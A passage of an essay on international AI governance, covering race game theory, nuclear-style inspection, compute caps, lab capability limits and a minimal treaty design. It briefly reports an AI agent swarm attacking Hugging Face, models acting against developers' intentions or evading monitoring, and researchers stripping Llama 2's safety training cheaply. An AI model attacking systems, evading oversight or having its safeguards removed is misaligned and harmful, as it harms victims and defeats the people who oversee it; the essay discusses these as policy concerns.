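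Military uses are harder still, because an army that shows outsiders how well its AI works also shows its enemies. Governments began discussing autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva in 2014, but those talks run by consensus, so a single country can block a text. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government can check whether the other keeps this promise, but neither has much to gain by breaking it, whereas other military promises would be more tempting to break.

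### A race between two states

A simple game shows why the temptation matters. Countries X and Y each decide whether to test their most capable AI models thoroughly or rush them into use. The first number in each cell is X's payoff and the second is Y's.

| | Y tests | Y rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **X tests** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **X rushes** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If country Y tests thoroughly, country X gets 4 by testing and 3 by rushing. If Y rushes, X gets 0 by testing and 2 by rushing. Each country does best by matching the other, a situation game theorists call a stag hunt. A shared standard can be enough here, because it defines thorough testing and neither country gains by breaking it alone.

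X still has to trust Y to test. If X thinks Y will test with probability p, X expects a payoff of 4p from testing and 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, from rushing. Testing is better only if p is more than two thirds. Published test results and visits by outside evaluators could raise X's confidence above that level without any penalties for rushing.

Now suppose a lead of a few months would bring a large military advantage, so that rushing alone is worth 6 instead of 3.

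| | Y tests | Y rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **X tests** | 4, 4 | 0, 6 |
| **X rushes** | 6, 0 | 2, 2 |

Whatever Y does, X now does better by rushing, and the same is true for Y. Both therefore rush and get 2, although each would have got 4 if both had tested. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a better standard does not solve it, because both countries may know exactly what good testing involves and still skip it.

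Verification can change the result. Suppose X and Y agree to test, and each is free to start rushing as soon as it catches the other cheating. A country that cheats gets 2 if it is caught early and 6 if not. If the chance of being caught early is d, cheating is worth 2d + 6(1 − d), or 6 − 4d, on average. That is less than the 4 each country gets when both test if d is more than one half.

| What happens to a cheat who is caught | Cheat's payoff | Chance of detection needed |
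|---|---|---|
| The other country starts rushing in time | 2 | More than 50% |
| The same, plus sanctions worth 4 | −2 | More than 25% |
| The other country finds out too late to catch up fully | 4 | No chance is high enough |

Inspectors have to detect breaches quickly, though they don't have to catch every one. A yearly inspection would be little use if a country could gain a decisive lead in one summer. False alarms also weaken the incentive to comply. If inspectors wrongly accuse an honest country one time in five and the agreement then collapses, honesty is worth only 3.6, and the chance of detection has to exceed 60% to deter cheating.

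People disagree about which table describes AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) fears that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. If X believed that rushing alone carried a one in four chance of a disaster worth −6, the value of rushing alone would fall to 0.75 × 6 − 0.25 × 6, or 3. The other payoffs would also fall whenever a country rushed, but each country would again do best by matching the other's choice. So good evidence about the danger, perhaps from the UN's scientific panel, could partly substitute for a treaty.

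Governments can believe AI is dangerous and still fear falling behind their rivals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety but keep its export controls, because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

The US and China took a small step in September 2026, when they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) notes that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel. By 17 November, neither government had said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes'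 *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The channel could keep either country from mistaking an accident for an attack, but neither could use it to find out whether the other was secretly rushing AI development.

### How nuclear inspectors work

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has the best-known system for catching that kind of cheating. Under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to build them and to let the IAEA check their nuclear material. Each country declares what it has, and inspectors check this by counting fuel rods, weighing containers and measuring radiation. They also leave seals and cameras behind, and wipe surfaces for particles that could reveal secret enrichment.

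The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, as roughly enough for one bomb. It aims to detect a loss of that size within a month when the material is unused and close to the form a bomb needs. In 1991 inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme alongside the sites it declared. The agency responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit more places at short notice in countries that accept it.

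The IAEA can't force countries to comply, but its board can report them to the UN Security Council, whose members decide what to do. In 1992, samples that inspectors took in North Korea suggested that it had produced more plutonium than it had declared. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. Other governments failed to prevent the test in the 14 years after the inspectors' warning.

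Chesterman (2021), in *Weapons of Mass Disruption*, proposes an International Artificial Intelligence Agency modelled on the IAEA. He would leave most risks to industry standards and use the agency to enforce a few "red lines", such as those against weaponised or uncontainable AI. He doubts that scientists could enforce these limits by themselves. Biologists agreed in 1975 to postpone the most dangerous gene-splicing experiments, but almost all of those at the meeting worked for public institutions, and most of the field's leaders could fit into one conference. AI researchers are far more scattered and work for competing companies.

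Chesterman also explains that the offer of help with peaceful nuclear technology persuaded countries to accept nuclear inspections. In 1946 the United States, Britain and Canada proposed an international body that would control everything from uranium to power stations, and the Soviet Union refused. President Eisenhower made a more attractive offer in 1953, promising this help to countries that gave up the bomb.

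The nuclear bargain, in which states accept inspections in return for access to the technology, would be hard to repeat for AI because companies already sell it almost everywhere. Poorer countries might still accept inspections in return for computing power. But AI inspections would also be harder to carry out. If 25 kilograms of uranium go missing, the store weighs less, but someone can copy a model's weights onto a portable drive and leave the original in place. Nobody has agreed, either, on how much AI capability is equivalent to one bomb.

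The largest difference between nuclear controls and an AI agreement is who must accept inspectors. The five countries that the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers don't have to open all their nuclear sites. The treaty mainly stops other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons, whereas an AI agreement would have to restrain the countries that lead in AI.

### Counting chips instead

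The advanced chips that companies use for training may be the closest thing to uranium in AI. A training run of 10^26 operations would need roughly 32,000 chips for 90 days if each chip performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about what Nvidia's H100 achieves in practice. That many chips need a large building and a great deal of electricity, so they are much harder to hide than a file.

Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose a "pause button" that would let governments stop the largest training runs. A global registry would track chips from the factory to the data centre, and sellers would have to verify their customers' identities. Some chips would have a tamper-proof cap on computing or need periodic relicensing. Governments could also limit how many chips companies make or export. The paper treats setting rules,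 enforcing them and verifying compliance as separate tasks that are all necessary. It acknowledges that some of the hardware is not fully developed.

A fixed cap on computing also goes out of date. Researchers estimated in 2024 that the computing needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a model that needs 10^26 operations today would need 10^25 in a little over two years, and about 3,200 chips could then train it in 90 days. Al Ramiah and colleagues would let an expert panel lower the cap when tests show that developers need less computing for the same performance.

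This is already a practical problem. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had each used less than 10^26 operations, and many had used far less. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026) reports that some of these models advanced the state of the art. A treaty with a cap of 10^26 operations would not have covered them.

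A few governments can control who buys the most advanced chips without a treaty, because only a few companies make them. The United States has restricted sales to China since 2022. But export controls slow a rival without restraining the country that imposes them, so they give China no reason to open its data centres to inspectors. An agreement in which both sides accept limits could give it one.

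### Can the laboratories set their own limits?

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, called for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. A company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit.

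OpenAI wants to measure capability by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 4 means the model is as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing between four equally likely options, so a lower number is better. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's own figures on 22 November. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's comment that perplexity is a better basis for limits than computing power alone, because much recent progress comes from using it more efficiently.

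Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's figures for pretraining loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity, and offered to work on shared measures. But he thinks loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It covers only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and leaves out reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and gets feedback.

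The Chinese news report *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026) gives Kaplan's examples of models whose loss doesn't match their capability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Kaplan adds that a company could make its loss look worse without weakening the model. A limit might also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. He would also track overall capability after training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

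One estimate suggests that the limit would slow progress but not stop it. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov finds that among openly available reasoning models, those with the same perplexity improved about 52% as fast as the best models overall (plausible range 35% to 75%). If this also holds for the leading companies' private models, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

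The companies would also have to agree on how to measure it. Faisal (2026) points out in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that OpenAI and Anthropic each test on their own data in their own units, so nobody can compare their numbers directly. They would need a common set of test documents and someone to keep it secret, since a developer could otherwise train on it. An independent technical body could do this without a treaty.

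Companies could still ignore the limit even if it were based on a better measure. As Constantin notes, OpenAI's post doesn't specify the first threshold, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that ignored it. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". The pause shows that a company can restrain itself for a time, but the competitive disadvantage gives its rivals a reason not to follow.

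The White House has mostly left the matter to the companies. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord that President Trump called "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that the accord calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight, but describes it as self-regulation. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks why the industry should police itself, and points out that Amodei wants to slow the AI race while his company, Anthropic, is currently winning it.

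Amodei agrees that companies need help from governments. He writes that some forms of coordination are legally difficult, presumably because rivals that agree to hold back products can look like a cartel. In his November essay, he asks for legislation on risk assessment, audits, embedded evaluators and the pace of development, including speed limits on AI that improves itself. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that the American government could already make its companies slow down with very little preparation. If so, limits on American laboratories require government action but not a treaty. A treaty becomes necessary if Washington would otherwise abandon the limits for fear that Chinese laboratories were ignoring them.

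### Havens, downloads and disasters

A company can also move to a country that won't act against it. If it sells an ordinary service, other governments can close their markets to it, and a group of them could put its host country on a list like the FATF's. These threats mean less to a criminal company whose agents break into bank accounts, and investigators need the host country's help to seize its servers or arrest its staff.

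The Council of Europe's 2001 convention on cybercrime provides for that kind of help. Its roughly 80 parties must outlaw hacking, preserve digital evidence quickly on request and staff a contact point around the clock. But Russia, where many ransomware gangs operate, never joined. A treaty can speed up cooperation between willing governments, but it can secure help from a country where criminals operate safely only if that country joins and complies.

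Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are harder to control. A regulator can fine the company that released one but can't retrieve the copies. Safeguards inside the model may not last either. In 2023, researchers removed the safety training from one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200. Any limit therefore has to apply before release, and one capable country outside the agreement can make a dangerous model available to everyone.

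There are good reasons to keep such a limit narrow. If the freelancer's platform used an open-weight model, country C's investigators could run the exact version that suspended her without help from a company in country A. A ban on all open weights would remove that option, even though most models don't pose the danger the ban is meant to prevent.

Compensation doesn't work for the largest disasters. Suppose a company runs a 1% risk each year of causing $300 billion in damage, but could pay only $30 billion before going bankrupt. The expected damage is $3 billion a year, but the company's own expected loss is only $300 million. If it cares only about money, it will refuse to spend $1 billion a year to remove the risk, even though society as a whole would gain. Compensation also can't help people who have died. A government can require safeguards instead of relying on lawsuits, but people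 abroad then depend on laws they had no part in making.

States have agreed to accept liability for some dangerous activities. Under a 1972 treaty, a country that launches a space object must pay for any damage it does on the ground, even if nobody was careless. After a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union paid C$3 million, half of what Canada had claimed. An AI treaty could make a company's home state pay any damages the company can't. Such a treaty would need good records, though, because a swarm of AI agents is harder to trace to a state than a satellite is.

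### A design with one treaty in five parts

The Carnegie Council for Ethics in International Affairs, an American non-profit, has a design for governing AI that would give treaties only a small role. *Given the Absence of Hard Law, the Roles for Soft Law Functions*, by Wallach, Reuel and Kaspersen, describes the design's five components, which came out of expert workshops in 2023. The table's last column adds the closest existing or proposed example of each.

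| Component | Needs a treaty? | Closest example |
|---|---|---|
| A neutral body that tracks which laws, practices and standards are winning acceptance | No | The OECD's policy observatory |
| A body with limited powers to enforce global standards | Yes | None |
| Tools for certifying that organisations meet standards | No | ISO/IEC 42001 audits |
| Software for auditing systems and reducing risk | No | Wasi and colleagues' risk manifest |
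| A Global AI Observatory to inform governments and fill gaps left by other institutions | No, although one would help | The UN's scientific panel |

Wallach and colleagues would prefer a treaty but don't think the other work can wait for one. They cite the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which was not binding when governments adopted it in 1948. Starting before a treaty seems sensible, because future inspectors would need the standards, tools and records anyway. But the four components that don't need a treaty mostly provide information and trust. These can solve a stag hunt, where states do best by cooperating if others do, but not a prisoner's dilemma, where each state gains by cheating even if others cooperate. If no treaty follows, the regime will be weakest where states have most to gain by cheating.

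### Can anyone enforce a treaty against a great power?

Sceptics reply that a treaty would not solve that problem either, and they are right if enforcement means forcing a great power to obey a court. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States owed Nicaragua reparations for supporting armed rebels there. The United States refused to comply and vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to do so. China likewise ignored a 2016 tribunal ruling against its main claims in the South China Sea.

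Great powers sometimes keep agreements because they want the other side to keep them too. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 they had eliminated 2,692 missiles, with each country's inspectors watching at the other's bases. No court could have punished either country, but each could leave the agreement if the other cheated, as the United States did in 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile.

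Monitoring seems to have mattered a great deal. The Soviet Union had also joined the 1972 convention against biological weapons, which has no inspections, and secretly built a huge biological weapons programme. The comparison is only partly encouraging for AI, because model weights, like germs, are easier to hide than chips and data centres, which are more like missiles. That is the best argument for starting with chips and data centres.

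A government can also write a treaty into its own law. In 1998 Congress passed a law to carry out the Chemical Weapons Convention, making it a crime for Americans to build the banned weapons and letting international inspectors into private chemical plants. An American company that breaks these rules can be prosecuted in the United States, even if no foreign court has jurisdiction over it. Domestic law works better against companies than against secret military projects, because a government is unlikely to prosecute a project it wants.

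None of these answers guarantees that states will comply. Hoffman's team found no measurable effect from security treaties as a group. But a treaty against racing would not need perfect compliance if it made states expect to do worse by cheating than by holding back.

### The shortest useful treaty

States can leave standards for ordinary products, company audits and most fines to domestic law and voluntary cooperation. They would need to agree on five matters, in one treaty or several:

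1. **Military uses that every party gives up.** The easiest place to start is AI control over the use of nuclear weapons, because Washington and Beijing have already renounced it.
2. **Limits on the most dangerous models.** These must apply to governments as well as companies, and before anyone publishes the weights. A technical body should choose the measures and update them.
3. **Inspection and the right to respond.** Inspectors need access to large data centres and chip records often enough to catch a breach before it produces a decisive lead. A country that catches another cheating must be free to suspend its own promises.
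4. **Warnings and help across borders.** Each state must quickly tell others about incidents that threaten them, preserve the evidence, and act against companies on its territory that attack people abroad.
5. **Payment for disasters.** If a company can't pay for the harm it does in other countries, its home state must cover the rest.
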